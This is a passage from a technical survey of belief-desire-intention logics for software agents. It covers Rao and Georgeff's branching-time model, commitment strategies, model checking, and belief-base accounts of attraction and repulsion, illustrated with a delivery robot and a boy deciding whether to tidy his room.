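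The definition is easier to defend as a specification for software. A designer who wants a robot to finish its deliveries can check a complete run of the program for any delivery the robot dropped while believing it neither finished nor impossible. It doesn't matter for this check that the result depends on later events. According to Creel, Cohen and Levesque intended the theory for this use, rather than as a logic for agents to reason with. He credits it with a part in an industrial robotics application by Jennings and in Tambe's STEAM, an architecture for teams of agents. Herzig and Lorini are less impressed by its practical record, and describe the 1990 paper as a mandatory reference that few people have applied.

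## Rao and Georgeff: beliefs, goals and intentions over branching futures

Suppose the delivery robot thinks two futures are possible, one in which it delivers the parcel at nine and one in which it doesn't. Cohen and Levesque's theory represents these as two lines in the robot's belief set but doesn't show why there are two. The robot might not know whether the street door is locked, or it might know that the door is open but not yet have decided to go in. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 model separates ignorance from choice by making each possible world a tree of futures. It also gives intention its own relation instead of defining it from beliefs and goals.

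### Worlds as trees

Each tree has a single past and a branching future. If the robot is unsure about the facts, it has several trees in its belief set. If it is free to act in different ways, a single tree has several branches. Rao and Georgeff compare this with the decision trees of decision theory. The arcs leaving a chance node correspond to different worlds, and those leaving a decision node correspond to branches within one world.

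Labels on the branches identify events and show whether each one succeeded or failed. A thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who never tries leave the world in three different states, so the model distinguishes all three cases.

The language has two kinds of formula. A state formula is true or false at a point in a tree, and a path formula is true or false of a single path through it. The operators F ("eventually") and G ("from now on") work along a path, as in the linear theory. So does U ("until"), except that φ U ψ is now also true of a path on which φ holds forever and ψ never comes about. Two further operators turn path formulas into state formulas, and three more describe the agent. With w for a tree and t for a point in time:

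- optional ψ is true at t in w exactly when ψ is true of at least one path that starts at t in w.
- inevitable ψ is true at t in w exactly when ψ is true of every path that starts at t in w.
- Bel φ is true at t in w exactly when φ is true at t in every tree in the belief set B(w, t).
- Goal φ and Intend φ have the same clause, with a goal set G(w, t) and an intention set I(w, t) in place of the belief set.

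"Optional F d" means that some future contains a delivery, and "inevitable F d" means that every future does. The three sets depend on t as well as w, so the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions can change over time. Below, "belief trees", "goal trees" and "intention trees" are the trees in the corresponding sets.

Beliefs obey KD45. Goals and intentions only have to be consistent, meaning their sets of worlds are never empty. All three attitudes are closed under logical consequence, as in the static model, and Rao and Georgeff accept this as the usual drawback of possible-worlds semantics.

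Because intention has its own accessibility relation, whether an agent intends something depends on its current state, not on what it does later. Someone who intends to go to the theatre but changes their mind at six still intended to go before then, whereas the 1990 definition without an escape clause implies that they never did.

### Strong realism

So far the three sets are independent. Rao and Georgeff connect beliefs and goals with a condition they call strong realism, under which every belief tree has a goal tree that is a sub-tree of it. A sub-tree contains only paths from the larger tree, possibly all of them, and the same facts hold at every point the two trees share. The agent forms a goal tree by cutting away futures it doesn't want.

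It follows that if an agent has an option as a goal, it believes that it has that option. For the robot and its delivery, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose Goal(optional F d) is true, so every goal tree has at least one path with a delivery.
2. Take any belief tree b. By strong realism, some goal tree g is a sub-tree of b.
3. The path with the delivery in g is also a path in b, and the same facts hold along it. So optional F d is true in b.
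4. Since b could be any belief tree, Bel(optional F d) is true.

The third step fails for "inevitable". Even if every path in g contains a delivery, b may have paths without one, because the robot gets from b to g by removing paths. The result therefore covers only what Rao and Georgeff call O-formulas, in which "inevitable" occurs only within the scope of a belief, goal or intention operator. Denying that something is an option counts as using "inevitable", since "it is not an option that the resident wakes" means that she inevitably stays asleep.

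A robot with a delivery to make normally has the stronger goal, inevitable F d, because its goals leave out every future without a delivery. Each point in a tree has at least one path leading from it, so anything inevitable is also optional. The robot therefore believes that a delivery is optional, but it needn't believe that one is inevitable.

A second condition of the same form requires every goal tree to have a sub-tree that is an intention tree. The same four steps show that an agent that intends an option also has it as a goal, and therefore believes it has that option.

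In the static model, the condition B⊆D left the robot with nothing to pursue, because it could want only what it already believed. Strong realism applies the same condition to trees. If no tree branches, each tree's only sub-tree is itself, so every belief tree must also be a goal tree. Branching makes the condition usable because the robot can want every future to contain a delivery while believing only that some do. The robot still can't want something to be true now unless it already believes it. For example, if it has no opinion on whether the resident is asleep now, it can't have her being asleep now as a goal. That seems harmless, since the robot can't change the present.

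### The robot's trees

At nine the parcel is undelivered and the resident is asleep. The robot can take the lift, take the stairs or wait in the van, and it believes that a delivery by either route will wake the resident. It has one belief tree, b. The delivery-only robot has two goal trees and two intention trees:

```
b    ¬d¬w ──┬── lift ────> dw
            ├── stairs ──> dw
            └── wait ────> ¬d¬w

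g1   ¬d¬w ──┬── lift ────> dw        g2   ¬d¬w ──┬── lift ────> d¬w
            └── stairs ──> dw                    └── stairs ──> d¬w

i1   ¬d¬w ───── stairs ──> dw        i2   ¬d¬w ───── stairs ──> d¬w
```

For simplicity, nothing changes after the last situation on each branch. Strong realism holds because g1 is a sub-tree of b, and the condition on intentions holds because i1 is a sub-tree of g1 and i2 is a sub-tree of g2.

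Delivery is inevitable in both goal trees and both intention trees, so the robot has delivery as a goal and intends it. It also intends to take the stairs, although its goals would allow it to take the lift. Waking the resident is neither a goal nor an intention, since she stays asleep in g2 and i2.

The tree g2 is not a sub-tree of b, so the robot has a goal tree that it believes impossible. Strong realism permits this because it requires a goal tree for every belief tree, but not the reverse. The delivery-only robot of the static model relied on the situation d¬w in the same way. Without g2 and i2, the robot would have the waking as a goal and intend it.

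The quiet-delivery robot doesn't pass, because its goal is inevitable F(d ∧ ¬w). To have that goal, it would have to believe that a quiet delivery is an option, and b contains no quiet delivery. It can keep delivery as its goal and accept the noise, or it can keep the wish for quiet and stay in the van without delivering.

### How much an agent must believe before it has a goal

Strong realism applies to *every* belief tree, which makes it demanding when the agent is unsure of the facts. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the street door is locked, and can't deliver the parcel if the door is locked. It then has a belief tree for a locked door, in which no path contains a delivery. Some goal tree must be a sub-tree of this one, so that goal tree contains no delivery either. Delivery therefore can't be the robot's goal until it has ruled out a locked door. In the meantime it can have the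 goal of delivering if the door is unlocked, or of trying the handle. But we would ordinarily say that a courier walking up to a door that may be locked already has the goal of delivering the parcel.

The condition is very weak in another respect, because an option is any path in the tree, including one that depends on luck or on somebody else. Rao and Georgeff say explicitly that the events leading to the goal may be the agent's own or another agent's. Someone who buys a lottery ticket has a belief tree with a path on which the ticket wins. She can cut away all the other paths and so have the goal that she inevitably wins, and she can intend it too. The labels on the branches record success and failure, but the definition of a sub-tree does not distinguish between removing a branch because the agent refuses to act and removing one to rule out bad luck.

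### The asymmetry thesis and side effects

Bratman's asymmetry thesis holds that a rational agent may intend something without believing that it will happen, but not while believing that it won't. *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* adds that agents can violate consistency principles of this kind, but are open to criticism as irrational when they do. A logic that adopts the consistency principle as an axiom has no models in which an agent violates it, so it describes only agents that are rational in this respect.

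The 1991 model satisfies the thesis if "it will happen" means inevitable F φ and "it won't" means that φ is not an option. An agent that intends inevitable F φ must believe that φ is an option, so it can't believe that φ won't happen in this sense. It may still believe that its attempt could fail, in which case its belief trees contain paths on which φ never happens.

The model does worse on a more general version of the thesis, which covers every formula φ. The delivery-only robot has the goal that delivery be inevitable, but it believes that delivery is not inevitable, because it could wait in the van. So it has a goal whose negation it believes. Options and present facts raise the opposite problem, since the agent can't have one as a goal without already believing that it holds. This fits Rao and Georgeff's judgment, in their second 1991 paper, that their first logic models only a weak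 form of the thesis.

Rao and Georgeff's two other tests concern overcommitment. An agent that believes the earth will always be round should not have to adopt this as a goal, nor should it have to adopt the side effects of its goals as goals. Both should hold even if the agent never gives up the relevant beliefs. Strong realism passes both tests because the agent can always have a further goal tree, outside its beliefs, in which the unwanted fact is false. They point out that such an agent can still reason about the side effect. For example, a dental patient can expect pain without intending it, and bring a strong painkiller.

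The table below, worked out from the truth clauses, compares strong realism with Cohen and Levesque's inclusion and Sadek's overlap. In the last two, each world is a single sequence of events. "Any φ" includes formulas that contain "inevitable".

| Combination | A rational agent | Realism (goals inside beliefs) | Strong realism | Weak realism (overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal that φ happen, no belief that it will | may have it | allowed | allowed | allowed |
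| Goal that φ happen, belief that it never will | may not | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Goal φ and belief ¬φ, for any φ | may not | excluded | allowed for some φ with "inevitable" | excluded |
| Goal φ without belief φ, for any φ | may have it | allowed | excluded for options and present facts | allowed |
| Belief φ without goal φ | may have it | excluded | allowed | allowed |
| Goal φ, belief that φ brings ψ, no goal ψ | may have it | excluded | allowed | allowed |

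In the last row, the entry for realism covers plain goals. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals do better, but only if the agent's belief about the side effect changes at some point.

Weak realism passes every row, but it is hard to apply to trees. If the belief and goal sets must share at least one whole tree, then b, the robot's only belief tree, must also be a goal tree. Delivery is not inevitable in b, so merely believing that it could wait prevents the robot from having inevitable delivery as a goal. A better version would require only that *some* goal tree be a sub-tree of *some* belief tree. The robot could then aim to deliver while unsure about the door, and the quiet-delivery robot would still fail.

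Under strong realism, a modeller can also distinguish Bratman's two bombers before either takes off. Strategic Bomber has an extra goal tree in which he destroys the factory and the children survive, and Terror Bomber has none. In the linear theory, a modeller could distinguish them only if their beliefs later changed. But the logic permits the extra tree without a rule for when an agent has one, so the modeller still has to decide on other grounds which man intends the deaths. The logic also allows an agent to intend an end without intending the necessary means. If the robot can deliver only by ringing the bell, it may still have a goal tree with a delivery and no ringing, and then it intends to deliver without intending to ring.

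### Does an agent do whatever it intends to do next?

Nothing so far makes the robot move. Rao and Georgeff add an axiom for this:

Intend(does(e)) → does(e)

Here e is a primitive event, which the agent can perform directly in a single step. The formula does(e) means that on every path the agent's next step is e, whether e succeeds or fails. So if the robot intends to press the bell next, it presses it, but the bell may be broken. The axiom doesn't cover complex actions, and it allows the agent to do things it never intended.

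Meyer and colleagues find this axiom rather strict, because an agent might reasonably postpone what it intends. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the axiom applies only to intentions about the very next step. It doesn't apply to a robot that intends to press the bell at some point, since that intention is inevitable F does(e).

A different consequence seems more troublesome. Another of their axioms is that an agent believes it has the intentions it has. The agent also believes every valid formula, including the axiom about acting. So if the robot intends to take the stairs next, it believes that it has this intention and that it does whatever it intends to do next. It therefore believes that it will inevitably take the stairs. All its belief trees now begin with the stairs, and the branches for the lift and for waiting have disappeared from b. A tree with those branches can describe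 the robot's beliefs only before it settles on its next step, or if the choice between the routes lies further ahead. At least for the next step, the logic also rules out intending to do something without believing that one will do it, which the asymmetry thesis is meant to allow.

Rao and Georgeff also acknowledge that an agent with several actions still open to it cannot act intentionally until it has chosen one. To address this, they suggest either treating deliberation as another action the agent can choose or changing the axiom so that the agent arbitrarily picks one of its intended actions.

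### Three strategies for keeping an intention

The conditions on the sets concern a single moment. How long an intention lasts is a separate matter, and Rao and Georgeff describe it with axioms that a designer can exchange. A *commitment strategy* is a rule that says when an agent may drop an intention. They give three, which all concern intentions of the form Intend(inevitable F φ). With J as an abbreviation for that formula:

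- Blind commitment: J → inevitable(J U Bel φ)
- Single-minded commitment: J → inevitable(J U (Bel φ ∨ ¬Bel(optional F φ)))
- Open-minded commitment: J → inevitable(J U (Bel φ ∨ ¬Goal(optional F φ)))

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also drop the intention once it no longer believes that success is an option, and an open-minded agent may drop it once success is no longer among its goals.

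A blindly committed agent copes badly with failure. Suppose the parcel burns at ten. By strong realism, the robot can intend the delivery only while it believes that delivery is an option. Since it must keep the intention until it believes it has delivered the parcel, it can never accept that the parcel is gone. Rao and Georgeff also assume that agents eventually drop each of their intentions, so the robot must at some point believe, falsely, that it has delivered the parcel. If we add that its beliefs are always true, the delivery must actually take place, so the logic rules out the fire. The linear theory had a similar theorem, from which Singh derived that Helmut Kohl would reach the top of Mount Everest.

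The assumption that agents eventually drop every intention contradicts the truth clause unless it is restricted. The sentence "the parcel has arrived or it hasn't" is true in every intention tree, so by the truth clause the agent always intends it and can't stop. Rao and Georgeff mention that one could limit the assumption to formulas about actions, but they present this as optional. That limit would also let an agent continue indefinitely with a task such as keeping a room warm.

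A single-minded robot gives up when it learns of the fire, but it cannot drop a goal just because the goal no longer serves a purpose. If the customer cancels the order, the robot still believes that it can deliver, so it has to go on intending to. Likewise, the student who planned to climb the dormitory wall must go on intending to climb it after someone has opened the door, because climbing is still possible.

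A single-minded agent may also give up too early. The formula lets it drop the intention when it *doesn't believe* that success is an option, even if it doesn't believe that success is impossible. A robot that hears the street door may be locked no longer believes that delivery is an option, because in some of its belief trees no path leads to delivery. Strong realism then forces it to drop the intention, although the door may well be open. Cohen and Levesque's agents are more stubborn in this respect, because they keep a persistent goal until they believe they can never achieve it. Rao and Georgeff nonetheless match Cohen and Levesque's "fanatically committed" agent with a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true.

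Open-minded commitment handles the cancelled order, since the robot can drop the goal and the intention together. But the axioms don't specify when an agent may drop a goal. A robot whose goals change with every new request satisfies the formula and may never deliver anything. The formula excludes only an agent that keeps the goal but drops the intention before believing it has succeeded. Cohen and Levesque's escape clause had much the same weakness.

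Rao and Georgeff also suggest an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means, so that it can change its aims without endlessly reconsidering its methods. Taken literally, this would still commit the student to climbing the wall, because climbing is her means and she can still do it. She could drop this commitment only if the logic recorded that she is climbing in order to get in.

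All three strategies avoid a puzzle that Drew McDermott published in 1982. A rescuer intends to save a girl called Little Nell from mortal danger. He is confident in his plan, so he believes she will be safe, and therefore drops the plan. In a linear model, unless one is careful, this belief looks like a reason to stop. In the branching model, he believes only that there is a path on which she is safe. As Meyer and colleagues explain, she may not be safe on other paths, so the belief gives him no reason to abandon the rescue.

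To show when commitment leads to success, Rao and Georgeff first prove that a single-minded agent will eventually believe it has succeeded if, until then, it keeps believing that success is possible. They concede that this result isn't very useful. The proof doesn't use the axiom about acting on intentions, so it applies equally to an agent that never acts intentionally. An agent also can't guarantee that it will keep believing success is possible.

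Rao and Georgeff then prove a version that depends on what the agent does. Suppose that the agent performs an action it intends at every step, and that it preserves its beliefs, so that if it expected success still to lie ahead after an action, it believes this once it has acted. A single-minded agent of this kind will come to believe that it has succeeded, and if its beliefs are true, it will have succeeded. Because the agent believes every valid formula, it believes this theorem too, and so has a reason to keep acting on its intentions. The assumption about preserving beliefs can fail when the agent meets a surprise, such as a robot finding that the lift it needs to get upstairs is broken and there is no other way up.

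### Checking formulas by algorithm

A designer using the logic may want to check that a specification is consistent, meaning that at least one model makes it true. The 1991 paper gave axioms but left open whether they were complete, meaning that every valid formula follows from them. Rao and Georgeff (1998), in *Decision procedures for BDI logics*, returned to the problem with a family of such logics. They complained that most existing formalisms had neither a strong semantic basis nor a sound and complete set of axioms, so it was unclear how they could help anyone build an agent. An algorithm that always decides consistency may still take too long. Dziubiński attributes the high complexity of checking consistency in multi-agent logics to the way they usually combine operators such as common belief and mutual intention with axioms for introspection and realism.

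Often the designer already has a model of the system and wants to know whether a particular formula is true in it. Checking this is called model checking. *A Model-Theoretic Approach to the Verification of Situated Reasoning Systems* (Rao and Georgeff, 1993) is an early work on verifying agents. A polynomial-time algorithm from that period allowed each world only a finite number of time points, which is enough for a decision tree but not for a robot that runs indefinitely.

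La Torre and Parlato (2020), in *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities*, removed this limit. They assume finitely many worlds and describe each by a finite diagram of states and transitions, which unrolls into an infinite tree. Three finite automata read the sequence of events so far. The current state of the first determines which worlds are compatible with the agent's beliefs, and the other two do the same for desires and intentions. The definition requires no realism condition, so a designer who wants one has to build it into the automata.

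The algorithm combines all of this into one graph, where each node records which world is under consideration, the current state of every world, and the state of each automaton. It labels each node with the parts of the formula that are true there, starting with the shortest. To evaluate "the robot believes φ" at a node, it checks whether φ is true at the corresponding nodes for all the worlds the belief automaton makes accessible.

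The graph grows quickly because each node records the state of every world. A world with three states has four possibilities, one for each state and one for the case where the present moment doesn't exist in that world. Six such worlds give up to 6 × 4⁶ = 24,576 combinations, not counting the automata, and ten give more than ten million.

The complexity results cover two versions of the language, CTL and CTL*. CTL allows one temporal operator after each "optional" or "inevitable", while CTL* allows any combination of temporal operators there.

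| Logic | Complexity class | Running time of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| CTL with belief, desire and intention | PSPACE-complete | exponential in the number of worlds, polynomial in the size of the formula and the automata |
| CTL* with belief, desire and intention | PSPACE-complete | as above, with a further exponential in the size of the formula |

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. CTL* is PSPACE-complete even without the attitudes, and adding them does not move it to a higher class. Ordinary CTL takes only polynomial time without the attitudes, and adding them makes it harder. If the number of worlds is fixed, the algorithm for CTL with the attitudes is also polynomial, so it may help to limit the agent's uncertainty to a few cases.

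La Torre and Parlato illustrate the method with a household robot that can fetch beer from the refrigerator and open the front door. It doesn't know whether there is any beer or whether anyone is at the door, so it starts with four belief worlds. If it comes back without beer, only the two worlds without beer remain, and if the doorbell rings, only the worlds with a visitor remain. They report that whenever the robot believes there is beer, it has the option of bringing some back. In the notation used here, this property is inevitable G(Bel beer → optional F fetched).

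However, the property is only trivially true. In Rao and Georgeff's belief automaton, the world with a visitor and no beer is accessible at every stage. By the truth clause, the robot therefore never believes that there is beer, so the property holds whatever the robot can do. For the same reason, a second property should also hold, that whenever the robot believes there is beer it can *always* bring some back, but they list it as false. A model checker can catch such mistakes if the designer also asks whether the robot ever has the belief in question.

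They built a prototype on top of an existing model checker and tested it on a few small benchmarks. Users have to write the three automata by hand. A positive answer applies to a real robot only if those automata match what the robot's program stores, and the logic does not guarantee that they do.

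## Computing belief and desire relations from stored beliefs

Like La Torre and Parlato's hand-written automata, the other models do not match the robot's actual program. In each, the modeller directly specifies which situations are compatible with an agent's beliefs and desires, but nothing in the robot's memory corresponds to the links between situations.

In *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, Alechina and Logan call a logic computationally grounded when its account of beliefs and goals is clearly related to a concrete model of the agent's computation. They quote Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge's complaint that "possible worlds semantics are generally ungrounded". A model checker needs the belief relation as input, but nobody has said how to extract one from a program. Alechina and Logan point to a verification project for an architecture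 whose official theory uses accessibility relations. To check actual programs, its designers instead represented the agent's beliefs as a finite list of formulas.

Belief operators make it easier to state general rules relating beliefs to goals, such as that no agent has as a goal something it already believes. Such rules would be hard to state if one described the program's memory directly, with one variable for "the agent believes p" and another for "the agent has p as a goal", because two unrelated variables would not show that both concern p.

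The second defect is size. A list of 30 basic statements has more than a billion valuations, so defining a relation between them means deciding whether it holds for each of more than 10¹⁸ pairs. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) uses the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own, to argue for more succinct models.

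If the relation holds between bare valuations, it also has the problem that the same facts always bring the same beliefs. Suppose the parcel is undelivered and the resident is asleep from nine until ten, and at half past nine the porter tells the robot that she is asleep. The valuation is the same before and after, so B(v) is the same too, and the model can't show the robot learning anything. A modeller can add a second world with the same valuation and a different belief set, but then has to say what distinguishes the two worlds. In a real robot, the difference would be in its memory.

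### Beliefs and desires as sets of program runs

An earlier answer starts from runs, the complete sequences of states a system can pass through. A program generates a set of runs. In the interpreted systems of Joseph Halpern and his colleagues, each state consists of a local state for every agent and a state for the environment. An agent knows whatever is true at every point where its local state is the same as it is now.

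*Observation-based Model for BDI-Agents* (Su, Sattar and colleagues, 2005) extended this to all three attitudes. Each agent has a set of belief runs, a set of desire runs and a set of intention runs. It believes φ if φ is true at every point on its belief runs where its local state is the same as now. Desire and intention are defined in the same way, using their own runs.

Su and colleagues' first example is a robot in a dirty room. The system's runs are those on which the room, once clean, stays clean. The belief runs are those that start with a dirty room, and the desire runs are the belief runs on which the room is clean at some point. On the intention runs, the room is clean by the next step at the latest. Because desire runs must be belief runs, the robot desires whatever it believes, and the side-effect problem returns. Intention runs don't have to be belief runs or desire runs. They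 allow this because an agent can carry out its intended actions and still miss its goal, or end up somewhere it had not thought possible.

Using a single set of belief runs fails when the robot observes something unexpected. If the room is clean at the start and the robot remembers seeing this, none of its belief runs matches its observations, so by the truth clause it believes everything. Su and colleagues therefore let an agent have several belief sets, desire sets and intention sets in a fixed order. The agent uses the first belief set that fits its observations. It then chooses the first desire set that lies inside that belief set and that one of its intention sets can serve. Finally, it chooses the first suitable intention set.

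A prototype model checker was tested on two robots cleaning a grid of nine squares. The first robot checks the squares it believes are dirty and calls the second to help. It wrongly believes that one clean square is dirty. The program confirmed in 0.68 seconds that whenever the first robot believes a certain corner is dirty, both robots eventually go there and clean it. In 0.60 seconds, the program rejected the claim that the first robot will clean the square it is wrong about, since the robot has no need to once it has looked.

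This ties the attitudes to programs, which the 1991 logic did not do. But these are three extra programs that the designer writes for belief, desire and intention.

Alechina and Logan raise a different objection, which applies to interpreted systems in general. Suppose a robot's present local state occurs in only one state of the whole system, and that state has only one successor. The robot then "knows" everything that is true in the next state, even if it has no program for predicting anything, because a fact about the whole system counts as a belief of one of its parts.

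Their own proposal derives beliefs directly from memory. If the memory location for a temperature sensor contains 20, a fixed translation gives the agent the belief that the outside temperature is 20 °C. The translation can also map every value above 20 to the single belief that it is warm. An agent can have beliefs in this way even if its program contains no formulas. A robot with two thermometers may believe both that it is warm and that it isn't. This contradiction doesn't give the robot any further beliefs, because it believes only what the translation yields. Its program has to perform any inference as a separate step, which takes time.

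### Putting the belief base into the state

Alechina and Logan's agents avoid believing too much, but it is often useful to know what an agent's information implies, even if the agent hasn't worked it out. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) defines both explicit and implicit belief. An agent *explicitly* believes the formulas stored in its belief base. It *implicitly* believes whatever it could deduce from those formulas together with what all the agents take for granted.

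The semantics derives implicit belief from explicit belief. A state consists of a valuation and one belief base per agent. A state S′ is epistemically possible for an agent at S if S′ satisfies every formula in the agent's base at S, and the agent implicitly believes φ if φ is true at all these possible states. This is the same truth clause as for Bel, but the relation now comes from the belief bases instead of the modeller. *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing* (2023) compares this with interpreted systems, which also compute the relation from a description of the state, but whose local states are abstract objects rather than lists of formulas.

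The delivery robot needs to store only one formula, d → w, to have the beliefs it had in the table of four situations. If the porter tells the robot that the resident is asleep, the robot adds ¬w to its base. This leaves only the valuation with no delivery and a sleeping resident, so the robot implicitly believes that it hasn't delivered the parcel, though it doesn't store ¬d. The state has changed even though the facts in the building have not, because the state includes the robot's base.

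A formula in one agent's base can also describe another agent's base. If the robot stores "the porter stores that the lift is broken", it considers possible only states in which the porter's base contains "the lift is broken". *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (2019) adds a *context*, the set of all states compatible with what the agents commonly believe. The states an agent considers possible must belong to the context, so a modeller can put shared knowledge there instead of copying it into every base.

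Implicit belief is still closed under logical consequence, and it need not be consistent. If the robot with two thermometers stores two conflicting readings as facts, no state satisfies its belief base, so it implicitly believes everything, although its explicit beliefs are only the two readings. A modeller who wants seriality has to exclude inconsistent bases.

### Attraction and repulsion

De Lima and colleagues get desires from the same list of formulas. They use special statements for the agent's being rewarded and being punished, which appear below simply as "reward" and "punishment". With these, a base determines three sets of states:

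- A state is *possible* for the agent if it satisfies every formula in its base.
- A state is *attractive* if it satisfies at least one formula α such that the base contains α → reward.
- A state is *repulsive* if it satisfies at least one formula α such that the base contains α → punishment.

The first definition uses "every" because one false formula rules a state out. The other two use "at least one" because a single reason is enough to make a state attractive or repulsive. If Bob believes that sunshine brings a reward and that ice cream does too, a sunny day without ice cream is attractive. A state can be both attractive and repulsive, for example if ice cream also gives Bob a headache. As the base grows, the set of possible states can only shrink, while the sets of attractive and repulsive states can only grow.

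The logic needs an operator on formulas to express what an agent is attracted *to*. De Lima and colleagues use what logicians call a *window* operator, under which an agent is completely attracted to φ if every state at which φ is true is attractive. Bob is therefore completely attracted to sunshine and completely attracted to ice cream. The desire operator of the earlier models would be a poor choice here because it reverses the condition, so that an agent desires φ if φ is true at every attractive state. Bob would then desire neither sunshine nor ice cream, because some attractive states lack sunshine and some lack ice cream.

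Complete attraction to φ requires every state at which φ is true to be attractive, whether or not the agent thinks that state possible. *Realistic* attraction requires this only of the φ-states the agent thinks possible. Repulsion has two corresponding operators, which makes five operators including implicit belief.

For formulas about plain facts, each operator comes down to a question of logical consequence. Let β be the conjunction of everything in the base, and let α₁, …, αₖ be the conditions that it links to reward. If the model contains every combination of facts and bases that the vocabulary allows, then:

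| Attitude to φ | Holds when |
|---|---|
| Implicit belief | β entails φ |
| Complete attraction | φ entails α₁ ∨ … ∨ αₖ |
| Realistic attraction | β and φ together entail α₁ ∨ … ∨ αₖ |

Suppose the delivery-only robot stores d → w and d → reward. It is completely attracted to delivery, but not attracted in either sense to the resident's waking, because she might wake without a delivery, which brings no reward. So the side-effect inference fails, and this requires no realism condition. However, the result depends on her having some other way to wake. If the robot also stores w → d, the only possible state in which she wakes includes a delivery and is therefore attractive. The robot is then realistically attracted to waking her, though still not completely attracted to it.

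The quiet-delivery robot, which had nothing to pursue, stores d → w and (d ∧ ¬w) → reward. It is completely attracted to a quiet delivery but believes that a quiet delivery is impossible. Here this combination is an ordinary case of wanting what one can't have, though it counted as a defect in the earlier logics. The robot isn't realistically attracted to delivery, because it believes that only noisy deliveries are possible.

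The window operator reverses the closure problem. The robot no longer has to want "a delivery or a woken resident", but an agent attracted to φ is always attracted to φ ∧ ψ, because every state that satisfies φ ∧ ψ also satisfies φ. A robot attracted to a delivery is therefore also attracted to a delivery that wakes the resident, as it would be under the basic notion of desire in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*. This is less of a problem if "attracted to φ" means only that φ is sufficient for some reward. The robot may also be repelled by the same delivery, if it stores w → punishment.

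An agent that believes φ is both realistically attracted to ¬φ and realistically repelled by it. Because the agent considers no state with ¬φ possible, it is vacuously true that all possible states with ¬φ are attractive and that all of them are repulsive. For example, a robot that is sure a building is still standing is both attracted to and repelled by the building having collapsed, whatever its base contains about rewards. Anyone using the logic to describe motivation should probably avoid this by counting these attitudes only when the agent considers their object possible.

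The definitions also depend on how the agent writes its beliefs down. Suppose Bob stores "if I tidy up, then if my mother is at home I get a reward". This is equivalent to "if I tidy up and my mother is at home, I get a reward", but only the second has the form α → reward, so only the second makes any state attractive. That may accurately describe a program that looks for rules of a certain form, though it is awkward for a theory of what agents want to derive different desires from equivalent beliefs.

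### Bob and his untidy room

De Lima and colleagues use the operators to define several states of mind. An agent that is attracted to φ and not repelled by it is motivated by φ, and one that is repelled and not attracted is demotivated. An agent that is both attracted and repelled is ambivalent, and one that is neither is indifferent. In their example, Bob would rather leave his room untidy than tidy it. Three speech acts could change his beliefs, and any two of them together reverse his preference.

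The following variant, with its own simple formulas, shows how two can succeed where one fails. Let t mean that Bob tidies his room. Let m, f and g mean that his mother, his father and his grandmother are at home this evening. Bob's base contains two formulas:

- t → punishment, because he finds tidying a chore
- (m ∧ f) ∨ (m ∧ g) ∨ (f ∧ g), because he knows that at least two of the three will be at home

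All attraction and repulsion here is realistic. Tidying repels Bob and doesn't attract him, so it demotivates him. He is indifferent to leaving the room as it is. If we define preferring one option to another as being demotivated by the second but not the first, Bob prefers to leave the room untidy.

Bob's mother now says that if she is at home this evening, she will reward him for a tidy room and punish him for an untidy one. Bob believes her and adds two formulas, (t ∧ m) → reward and (¬t ∧ m) → punishment. His preference stays the same because he still thinks it possible that his mother will be out and the other two at home, in which case tidying brings no reward and leaving the room untidy brings no punishment. Attraction requires *every* possible state with a tidy room to be attractive.

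Then his father makes the same announcement about himself, and Bob adds (t ∧ f) → reward and (¬t ∧ f) → punishment to his beliefs. At most one of the three adults will be out, so at least one of his parents will certainly be at home. Every possible state is now attractive if he tidies and repulsive if he doesn't.

| Bob has heard | Tidying | Leaving it untidy | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | demotivated | indifferent | leaving it |
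| one adult | demotivated | indifferent | leaving it |
| any two adults | ambivalent | demotivated | tidying |

The same argument works for any other pair, since at least one member of each pair will be at home. The promise and the threat in each announcement both matter. If two adults only promised rewards, Bob would be ambivalent about tidying and indifferent to leaving the room, and would prefer neither. If they only made threats, both options would demotivate him.

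Bob is still repelled by tidying after all three announcements. Adding formulas to his base shrinks the set of possible states and enlarges the attractive and repulsive sets, so it can create attraction and repulsion but not remove them. His grandmother might instead tell him that tidying isn't a punishment. If he adds t → ¬punishment to his base without removing t → punishment, no possible state has a tidy room, and he concludes that he won't tidy it. To persuade him, she would have to get him to give up the old belief, which requires a rule for revising beliefs as well as one for adding them.

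The modeller also has to choose a vocabulary that covers the announcements. A finite model lists the formulas that a base may contain, and each state combines facts with bases drawn from that list. If the list has only Bob's two original formulas, the model has no state where he has accepted his mother's announcement. The update then has no resulting state, so statements about what Bob prefers afterwards are trivially true or false. The vocabulary for this variant needs eight formulas, two for Bob's original base and two for each adult. With the six basic statements t, m, f, g, reward and punishment, that makes 14 yes-or-no items and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 states.

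### Checking a model without listing its states

The input to de Lima and colleagues' model-checking problem is the actual state, the vocabulary and the formula to check. The vocabulary implicitly defines the set of states, so nobody has to write them out. The vocabulary for Bob fits on a few lines.

The algorithm translates the question into a quantified Boolean formula, a propositional formula preceded by "for all" and "there is" over its true-or-false variables. Each basic statement has a variable, as does each formula that an agent might store. The translation of "Bob believes φ" uses a new set of variables, one for each item in the vocabulary, and means that all values satisfying every formula Bob stores also satisfy φ. "Bob is realistically attracted to φ" means that all values satisfying both φ and every formula Bob stores also satisfy one of the conditions for reward. A belief about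 another agent's beliefs needs a second set of variables, quantified inside the first. Existing solvers can then decide whether the formula is true.

They prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, like model checking for La Torre and Parlato's logic. The lower bound follows from *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures*, since the problem is already PSPACE-hard with the belief operator alone. The inputs differ, however. La Torre and Parlato's algorithm requires the designer to describe each world, whereas here the number of states can be exponential in the size of the input, and the problem still needs only polynomial memory.

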